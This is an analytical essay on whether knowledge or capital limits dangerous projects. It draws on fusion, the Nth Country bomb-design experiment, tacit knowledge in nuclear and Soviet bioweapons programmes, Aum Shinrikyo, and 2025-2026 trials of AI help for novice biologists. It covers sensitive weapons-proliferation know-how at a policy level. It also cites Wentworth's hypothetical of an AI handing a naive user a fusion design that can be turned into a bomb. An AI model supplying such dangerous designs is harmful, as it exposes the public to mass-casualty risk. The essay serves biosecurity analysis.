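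Asked about the longer term, the companies gave different answers: materials that can withstand neutrons, power efficiency, and self-sufficiency in tritium. These are gaps in human knowledge. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases fast neutrons that damage the reactor walls, and engineers do not yet know which materials would last for years in a working power station. A plant must also produce considerably more electricity than its own equipment uses. Tritium is so scarce that a power station would have to make its own as it ran, and nobody has done this at the necessary scale.

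Fusion is limited by missing knowledge as well as by capital and official permission. No government or company has a complete and correct design for a reactor, and much of the money going into fusion is spent on finding one. ITER is an experiment that will never supply the grid. An ordinary person who had such a design could not build the reactor with it alone, and it would be very valuable mainly to someone who was already rich. If the design halved costs, the average company would still need about $1.35 billion, and even the cheapest project in the survey would need $50 million. The builder would also need a site and a regulator's permission. The European Commission aims to have the rules, industrial support and finance for commercial fusion plants ready only by 2034.

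AI has supplied some of the missing knowledge. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that they had trained a system, by trial and error in a simulator, to control the magnets of a real experimental reactor and hold its hot gas in chosen shapes. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used a related method on an American machine to predict and avoid a type of instability that can end a run. This work helps control the gas, and better control may eventually make the machines smaller or cheaper, but it doesn't produce tritium or ensure that modules arrive on time.

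The AI industry has also helped fusion companies get capital. The survey report lists data centres' demand for electricity as a new driver of fusion development, and Microsoft and Google have each agreed to buy power from a fusion company.

### A generator in the garage

All of this assumes that a fusion reactor has to be big and expensive. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a thought experiment that the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2020, drops that assumption. Wentworth imagines asking "GPT-N", some future language model, for a cheap and simple fusion generator to build at home. The design works, and Wentworth shares it online so that everyone can have clean power. Wentworth doesn't think to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and other people soon notice that it can.

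Wentworth's main point was about the design of AI systems. The user in the story means well but doesn't know enough to ask the right question. They get exactly what they asked for, and a filter for malicious requests would find nothing wrong. In the comments, Wentworth compares this to a story about an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side, so pilots kept pulling the wrong one. The remedy was to change the lever. Wentworth wants AI systems that can judge for themselves whether an answer is safe, because nobody can take back a design once it is public.

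Wentworth stipulates that a good enough design brings the cost of a reactor down from billions to what a person can spend on a garage project. This bears on the argument about capital, and several readers objected to it or to what follows from it.

One reader called the premise far from reality and said the scenario treats design as the only hurdle. The reader argued that a builder would still have to procure materials and hide the work, and that the electricity needed to start a fusion reaction would attract an investigation of anyone but a state. The same reader mentioned a truck driver who had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Another reader replied that the copy was a toy, not a weapon, because it had no uranium in it, which supports the first reader's point about procurement.

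The objection about procurement is right about every nuclear project so far, but it doesn't fully answer the scenario, which assumes that the new design needs only things an ordinary person can get. A better reply is that physics may not allow a cheap, small and simple fusion generator, in which case no amount of intelligence will find one. A third reader doubted that a language model could find such a design even if one existed, because a system trained to continue human text would reproduce what people write about fusion, including the fact that nobody has a working power reactor. This is a fair point about a model trained only to imitate text, but it applies less to later models, which developers also train to solve problems.

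Despite the objections, knowledge can reduce the amount of capital a project needs. The weakest-link model, in which extra knowledge is useless to a baker who can't afford an oven, assumes that the baker needs one. If someone worked out how to bake good bread without an oven, the baker's existing savings would be enough.

Something like this does happen, but usually slowly and one obstacle at a time. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, rooms of people with mechanical calculators spent weeks on arithmetic that a cheap computer now does at once. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the standard method of copying DNA, which once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Both changes took decades of work by whole industries.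 Wentworth's scenario packs a much larger change into a single chatbot answer, so it is a poor forecast, but it is still a fair warning against assuming that a project will always cost what it does today.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Atomic bombs, by contrast, already exist, and in the 1960s the American government tested how much of their design was still secret. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has compiled what is known about the test. By the time it began, Britain, the Soviet Union and France had also built bombs, and officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next one to do so. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them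 the following year, and Pipkorn later left the project for a permanent post at the laboratory.

Livermore took care not to help the three by accident. It required them to avoid classified information and to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were close to an answer. It allowed them unclassified technical help, including the use of the laboratory's computers.

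The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years part-time, or three person-years in total. Dobson and Selden submitted their design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, then spent months briefing officials before anyone told them the result. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang" if built, of the same order as Hiroshima.

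Plutonium production is the major expense in the report's cost estimates, which assume that the country would have laboratories and factories for the weapon's parts. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, then around $10 million a year to run, partly for the salaries of several hundred people. The design, which was supposed to be the secret, was a trivial part of the job by comparison. It took three person-years of labour, which a workforce of 300 gets through in under four days.

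At a briefing, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded. Livermore chose its people strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Because nobody built the design, the experiment tested whether clever people could design a bomb, assuming someone else would provide the means to build it.

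An AI system with the abilities of those three physicists would therefore help a country very little. It would matter more to a group that already had fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, since fewer other obstacles would remain. Selden worried about this after the attacks of September 2001, and thought a terrorist group with real technical skill and a lot of resources could build a bomb. The National Security Archive takes a similar view. It calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Archive still finds it hard to fault the government for protecting design information, even though censors had cut most of the report it was publishing.

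### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine, from publishing "The H-bomb secret", an article in which the writer Howard Morland conjectured how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, and the magazine then ran the article. *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), describes how the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, because governments rarely sue to suppress wrong ones. Collecting and spreading information about the hydrogen bomb became a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report from 1956, declassified by mistake, on the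 public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the original weapons laboratory.

The case is a good argument against trying to suppress a single document inferred from public sources, but a weaker one against a general rule of not discussing the subject. Trying to suppress one article shows readers that it is worth reading, while a rule that covers the whole subject reveals much less.

Little seems to have followed from the publication. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so Morland's article was of no practical use to anybody who couldn't make an atomic bomb first, and those people still lacked the fissile material. The United States could risk dropping the case partly because it was not relying on secrecy alone.

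### Why control settled on fissile material

The United States relied more heavily on secrecy at first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Secrecy may have delayed these countries, but it didn't stop any of them.

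Fissile material is much easier to control than an idea. A country that wants plutonium needs a reactor and plants to process the fuel, and one that wants highly enriched uranium needs an enrichment plant. These are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. That makes them a chokepoint, a step that many harmful projects must pass through and that a few firms or authorities control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. Inspectors can measure a stock of plutonium and notice that some is missing, and the police may even get it back. Nobody can do that with a photocopy. (Biological materials are harder to account for, because living things multiply.)

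In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine. Control of nuclear material partly explains this, but it is impossible to say how much, because many rich countries with nuclear industries could have built weapons and decided not to. The evidence that control works is stronger for groups without a state behind them, none of which has ever made a nuclear weapon, although the physics has been in print for decades.

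According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, Pakistan acquired knowledge of uranium enrichment through the engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked with the European enrichment company URENCO. The case supports Li and colleagues' reply to 1a3orn's uranium example. Governments can leave physics textbooks unrestricted, but they closely guard know-how about producing the material for a bomb. A sensible nuclear secrecy policy would focus more on protecting that know-how than on protecting the general idea of a bomb.

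### Weapons knowledge that people can lose

Designing a bomb is harder than the account so far suggests, even once the material is available. Some of the scientists who founded Los Alamos underestimated the work too. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague, Edward Teller, not to bother joining, because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the material and the rest would be obvious. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

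In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue, with qualifications, that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons. If making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, textbooks will not be enough to replace the people who have that knowledge once they have retired or died without training successors. A later generation would then have to go through something like the original invention again.

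Their best evidence comes from countries that already had plans for a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the design still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan took several years to master it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds a case from inside the United States. When Livermore opened in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, its scientists had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests were embarrassing failures, although they were deliberately trying novel designs.

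MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who by the late 1980s worked with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had enough experience to make those judgements, and according to Dennis it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer.

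Part of the reason three beginners succeeded in three years in the Nth Country Experiment is that their task was different. The physicists at Livermore produced a design on paper, while most of the trouble in the Soviet, British and Chinese programmes was practical engineering. The Livermore report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop ever tried. Frank, who knew the experiment better than anyone, said when introducing the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider it much harder to transfer understanding.

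MacKenzie and Spinardi point out most of the weaknesses in the argument. Nearly every country that built a bomb had to make its own fissile material at the same time, so nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready. This is a serious problem because the argument is based on how many years each programme lasted. The designers they interviewed had a motive to stress experience, since many of them were defending nuclear tests against a proposed ban, although those who favoured a ban agreed about the need for judgement. No one can forget that the bomb is possible, which was among the most useful things that later countries learned from Hiroshima. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

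From the 1970s, Iraq tried to build nuclear weapons partly by buying machines that would substitute for skill. It had money, a large technical workforce, the published literature and a great deal of specialised Western equipment, though foreign governments intercepted some of its orders and Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. By the Gulf War of 1991, it had not produced enough material for one bomb or finished a design. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled people, and says those it had were still learning to use what the country had bought. Too many things went wrong at once to tell which mattered most, but the case shows that a rich state with the literature and the equipment can spend some fifteen years without getting a weapon.

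Dennis's estimate of the effect seems the most reasonable. A lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined state, but its programme will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to find out and respond. The same slowness helps disarmament, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse.

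The argument gives only limited support to the view that knowledge doesn't matter, since it implies that weapons depend on knowledge more than the uranium example suggests. But that knowledge is mostly practical experience, which a chatbot can neither provide nor withhold. An AI system could make the lack of experience less of a barrier by coaching engineers through their failures, or by running equipment that now needs an experienced operator. The designers' testimony doesn't show how much less, because the programs they found inadequate were simulations from the 1980s, which could calculate the result of a design but could not suggest what to try next.

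## Aum Shinrikyo: money without working know-how

Aum Shinrikyo fell well short of its aims despite having plenty of capital, which suggests that a shortage of capital is not the only limit on harmful projects. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult had money, land, trained scientists and legal protection, and it tried to make biological and chemical weapons that would kill on a huge scale. As far as anyone can tell, its biological weapons harmed nobody. Its chemical weapons killed 20 people in two attacks, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

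The most detailed study of the cult's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, and the rest of the team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. According to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, nobody seems to have questioned the key members in any detail about the biological programme before then, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The team did not interview the most important witness, the head of the biological programme.

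### What the cult had

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the Russian branch opened in 1991 and quickly became the cult's largest. The subcommittee's staff estimated that the cult had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and over $1 billion in assets, in a statement that a blog later reposted as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013). One insider told Danzig and colleagues that in the early 1990s the cult had as much money as its work needed. In 1990 it spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election and won hardly any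 votes.

The cult also had some institutional power. In August 1989 it gained legal recognition as a religious body, which brought tax advantages and considerable protection from the state. That protection mattered in the summer of 1993, when people living near its Tokyo headquarters complained about foul smells. The local authority received 118 complaints on 1 July alone, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Officials had asked to inspect the building the day before, but the cult refused. The officials took samples outside, but nobody tested for a weapon until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Even evidence of chemical weapons would not have been enough for a prosecution, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, as the columnist David Ignatius points out (quoted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*).

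The cult also had well-educated members. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor, and trained chemists worked on the chemical programme.

Aum's wealth was of little use where the people who controlled critical materials or expertise would not sell. The cult bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, but it never came near a nuclear weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, 2005) concludes from three case studies that Russian nuclear materials and expertise were more secure than many Western analysts had alleged.

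### What it achieved

Asahara hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and to topple the Japanese government, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*. The cult made its first biological attacks in 1990, and the authorities did not notice them. That autumn the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police had not known about. It returned to biological weapons in 1992 and failed again in 1993. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like Aum into wasting their time.

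The chemical programme did better. On 20 March 1995 members of the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252 by Ignatius's count. The attack fell far short of Asahara's war, but Danzig's team judged the programme more capable than the attack suggested.

The same organisation, with the same leader and money and facing the same police, failed completely at one kind of weapon and partly succeeded at another. This comparison is more useful than the usual one between the cult's wealth and its results, because anything that affected both programmes equally can explain why both fell short, but not why one did so much worse.

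### Why the biological programme failed

The simplest explanation is that the cult lacked the right expertise. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses, but the programme worked with bacteria, and Bleek thinks a lack of tacit knowledge about handling them was a large part of the problem. Danzig said when presenting the study that biological work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained chemists can get further from written instructions. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* counters this contrast with the view that tacit knowledge matters in every science, and with Collins's argument that people need it even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual. The difference may therefore be one of degree. If missing expertise was the cause, an expert adviser could have helped, although one who could only talk might not have helped enough.

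Other scholars put more weight on how the cult was run. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that its paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere impaired scientific judgement. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the nuclear and chemical efforts, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. For example, members went to an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that cause earthquakes. On this account, more expertise would have made little difference, because the cult wasted what it had. A trained chemist told Danzig's team that superiors had overruled him because of his low rank, and leaders like these could ignore a chatbot's advice just as easily.

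Aum's leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the skills they needed. This secrecy is usually treated as bad management, but Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same trade-off. The cult tried to recruit an experienced Russian engineer and failed. A chatbot might help with this problem, since a group can question it without recruiting anyone or letting another person into the secret, though the company that runs it may be watching.

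The cult also rushed its work. It built its chemical plant quickly, and the building had defects. A serious accident followed in July 1994, and the plant closed that December. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* describes the sarin used on the subway as "hastily produced". One insider thought that the cult would have achieved mass production with a few more years. An adviser might have saved the cult some time or told it to slow down, but could not have removed the reason for hurrying, which was partly fear of the police. Danzig's team found the policing remarkably lax, but even the expectation of a raid could badly disrupt the work.

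The last explanation is that the work is very hard. Rosenau concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than often claimed. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said much the same. They added that biological weapons are bad weapons because an attacker can't aim or time them. Bleek calls the cult's failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had got past the obstacle that stopped it, it would have faced several others.

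Comparing the two programmes helps to sort out these explanations. Bad leadership, secrecy and haste affected both, so they are weak explanations for the gap between them. Missing expertise and inherent difficulty remain, but they are hard to separate, because part of what makes a task difficult is that few people know how to do it. The comparison is rough, since the programmes had different staff and the cult did not always put equal effort into each. Danzig's team also calls the reasons for the gap complex. Still, the comparison suggests that the cult's strangeness does not fully explain its failures.

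### Soviet instructions that did not travel

State weapons programmes also seem to have struggled, which suggests that Aum's troubles did not come only from being a cult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her 2014 book. According to its publisher's description, the programmes rarely got the results they expected "whatever the magnitude of investment". She argues that the greatest barrier is a lack of access to specialised knowledge. A roundtable of scholars published by ISSF, an international security forum, agreed that the book's empirical work was outstanding.

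The clearest case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. An institute in Russia had designed a biological weapon and sent the factory extensive written protocols and samples, but the factory's staff still couldn't produce it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and staff then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

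The staff at Stepnogorsk had nearly everything a would-be terrorist lacks: a state's money, a factory, official protection, correct instructions and access to the people who wrote them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they lacked the tacit knowledge behind the instructions. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not be aware of it. Some belongs to a team as a whole and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's, and argues that they are worse in secret programmes because secrecy stops people from learning from each other.

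Like the nuclear weapons designers, former weapons scientists have some reason to stress how much depended on people like them. The five years at Stepnogorsk are harder to dismiss. The factory did eventually succeed, because its money paid for experts and for years of trial and error until the staff had developed their own know-how, which money alone could not replace. A state can protect a factory for that long. Aum also had the money for a long period of learning, but its secrecy and fear of the police made learning much harder.

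### Whether a chatbot would have helped

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, uses Aum to argue that AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons. He suggests that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding that some scholars attribute to the cult's lead biologist, and that an AI laboratory assistant might have coached him through work he failed to complete despite having relevant written protocols. Sandbrink notes that the cult failed for other reasons too, and describes the risks in his article as still largely speculative.

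In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn, whose two principles the sceptics rely on, calls the passage making the first suggestion "entirely speculation". 1a3orn considers the speculation reasonable, but treats it as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence, and says it doesn't show that a language model would give such a group more than the internet does. This seems right. A good textbook could also have corrected a basic misunderstanding, so the example fails the substitution principle. Aum is also a misleading baseline, because it did most of its work before useful web search engines existed. A similar group today would have far more information within reach, even without a chatbot.

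The second suggestion is more interesting, because the biologist had the written protocols and still failed. Sandbrink concludes that he needed someone to help him find out what was going wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably conclude the opposite, that further instructions are no use to someone who couldn't make the protocols work. She argues that people without a grounding in the field can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, and that even perfect advice doesn't give them laboratory skill. The first objection gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but the second does not. Sandbrink largely agrees with the second, since he expects AI assistants to help little with physical skills such as pipetting. He expects them to help more with undocumented tricks that people can put into words, and with problems that draw on several disciplines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that much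 of what a team knows can't be separated from the team.

Both of them think that a lack of know-how held the cult back more than a lack of money did. They disagree about what kind of know-how the cult lacked, and we can't tell from the history who is right, because Aum never had a patient expert adviser.

Whether Bleek's point about the many obstacles favours the sceptics, as is often assumed, depends on the kind of help a group receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a one-in-ten chance at each of four independent steps. Its chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. Advice that completely solves one step raises this to only one in 1,000, but advice that raises the chance at every step to one in two raises it to one in 16. Supplying a single missing fact would hardly have helped Aum, while steady coaching through the whole project might have helped a great deal, provided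 it could fix the problems at each step.

Aum and Stepnogorsk are good evidence that capital alone is not sufficient. What they lacked may have been hands-on skill, a team that had worked together for years, or a leader willing to listen, so these cases don't show that knowledge was the binding constraint or that an AI system could remove it by supplying knowledge. Nor does Aum's failure show that AI advice would be useless to another rich cult, which may be more competent. Danzig's team warns that failures both preceded and accompanied Aum's successes, so a group that keeps failing may still be learning.

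If poor management was a large part of the problem, the most useful advice for such a group might have had little to do with biology. Olvera notes that AI can help people plan and coordinate. Requests for that kind of help look much like those from any small business, so a filter that blocks dangerous biology would let most of them through.

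## Laboratory trials of AI help for beginners

Aum's lead biologist failed in the 1990s despite having money and written protocols. Nobody can test whether an AI adviser would have changed that result, but researchers can run a harmless version of the experiment by putting beginners in a fully equipped laboratory and giving only half of them access to AI.

### 153 beginners in one laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so not all were new to the science. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to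 use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how useful the models were without those safeguards.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus formed the core sequence, a stand-in for the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic code. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants knew the goal of each task, but they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

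In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The p-value was 0.76, which means that if AI made no difference, about three in four such trials would give a result at least as favourable to the AI group as this one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

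| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. Growing cells came closest to a clear result. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But this was one of several comparisons, and people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

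Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. It suggests that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). Under the model, the probability of at least some benefit is about 86%, and a very large benefit from the AI of that time is unlikely.

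In the chain model of a project, a 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent steps would multiply to nearly threefold, but the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was 1.32-fold, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the steps were not independent. The internet group's success rates at the three core tasks multiply to about 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three, so people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. This was partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Some beginners are probably also far more careful or capable than others, in which case a security agency can learn little from an average about the beginners who matter most to it.

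### What the free laboratory shows

Of the 153 participants, 144 did not complete the core sequence, although they had a free laboratory, all the materials and 156 hours. Capital was therefore not the only barrier. The participants may have lacked information, practice or time, and the trial doesn't show which. The AI of mid-2025 did not clearly remove the remaining barrier.

The trial also can't show how much capital matters, because the researchers gave it to everyone. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that these people could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project without more expertise or resources. Because the trial didn't include the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan stress most, it also couldn't test Li and colleagues' idea that knowledge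 helps people get past them.

The trial was too small for its success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% to prove that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if the odds tripled. Amodei reported that, at about that time, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. The trial's 95% range for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

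Bigger trials would help, but they are hard to organise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run them, not the cost. This trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. By the time they published the results, in February 2026, the models they had tested were more than half a year old.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

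The same models did well on written biology tests, so their small effect in the laboratory needs explaining. Participants did use them, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The heaviest AI users were not clearly more successful at growing cells than lighter users. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not notice wrong answers.

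Wrong answers were a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, which reconstructed what participants had done from their notebooks and their conversations with the models. The researchers looked closely at the DNA task, which starts with a planning step that is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle.

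Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 of the 60 had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 20% rate among all 60. The other 31 would have failed with their plans however good their manual skill was, and 17 people failed despite having a workable plan.

Suppose that perfect advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have finished the task, or 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. The 41% rate is generous, because people who planned well were probably also better than average at the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Even at that rate, more than half the people with a good plan would still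 have failed. Bad advice and lack of practice both held people back, but the original analysis attributed too much of the failure to lack of practice.

AI advice is improving faster than beginners' manual skills, which matters for predicting how much AI will help them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they cope much better with badly written questions, which beginners are especially likely to ask. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This forecast is reasonable, but they based it on checking the models' advice rather than on watching a new group of beginners follow it.

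Good advice also depends on working out what has just gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may leave out. Its newer model did better than the older one, but OpenAI still lists shortcomings in the models. Sandbrink thought that Aum's biologist had needed this kind of help with interpreting results, so progress on such tests would be more relevant to that argument than another high score on a factual exam.

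### How much of a barrier is inexperience?

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio challenged the belief that tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing harm. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise its common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment and conditions, or to diagnose an undocumented failure, can take years.

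Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it. They also claim that biosecurity professionals who rely on inexperience for protection are assuming that the necessary skills are rare, when many people have them. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering living things.

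Hong and colleagues' trial supports part of this. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone. However, seven in eight of the same group failed to produce the virus. The figures for students show how common basic skills are, but students learn them from teachers in working laboratories, so the figures are weaker evidence about a person working alone. They also don't measure the communal know-how that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks belongs to whole teams.

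If basic skills were enough, as Jia and colleagues argue, there would be far more capable people than the 30,000 that Peppin and colleagues cite or the 89,000 that Righetti estimates. Biological attacks would then be rare for some other reason, such as a lack of materials or motive. That is quite possible, and Amodei's argument about motive supports it. But in that case, teaching beginners basic techniques would add less to the danger than it seems to, since so many people already know them.

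Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different projects in mind. The history of state programmes concerns designing weapons and producing them in quantity, which required people to solve new problems for years. Jia and colleagues are writing about a much simpler project. The disagreement depends mainly on whether such a project could cause serious harm, and nobody should publish the kind of evidence that would settle that question.

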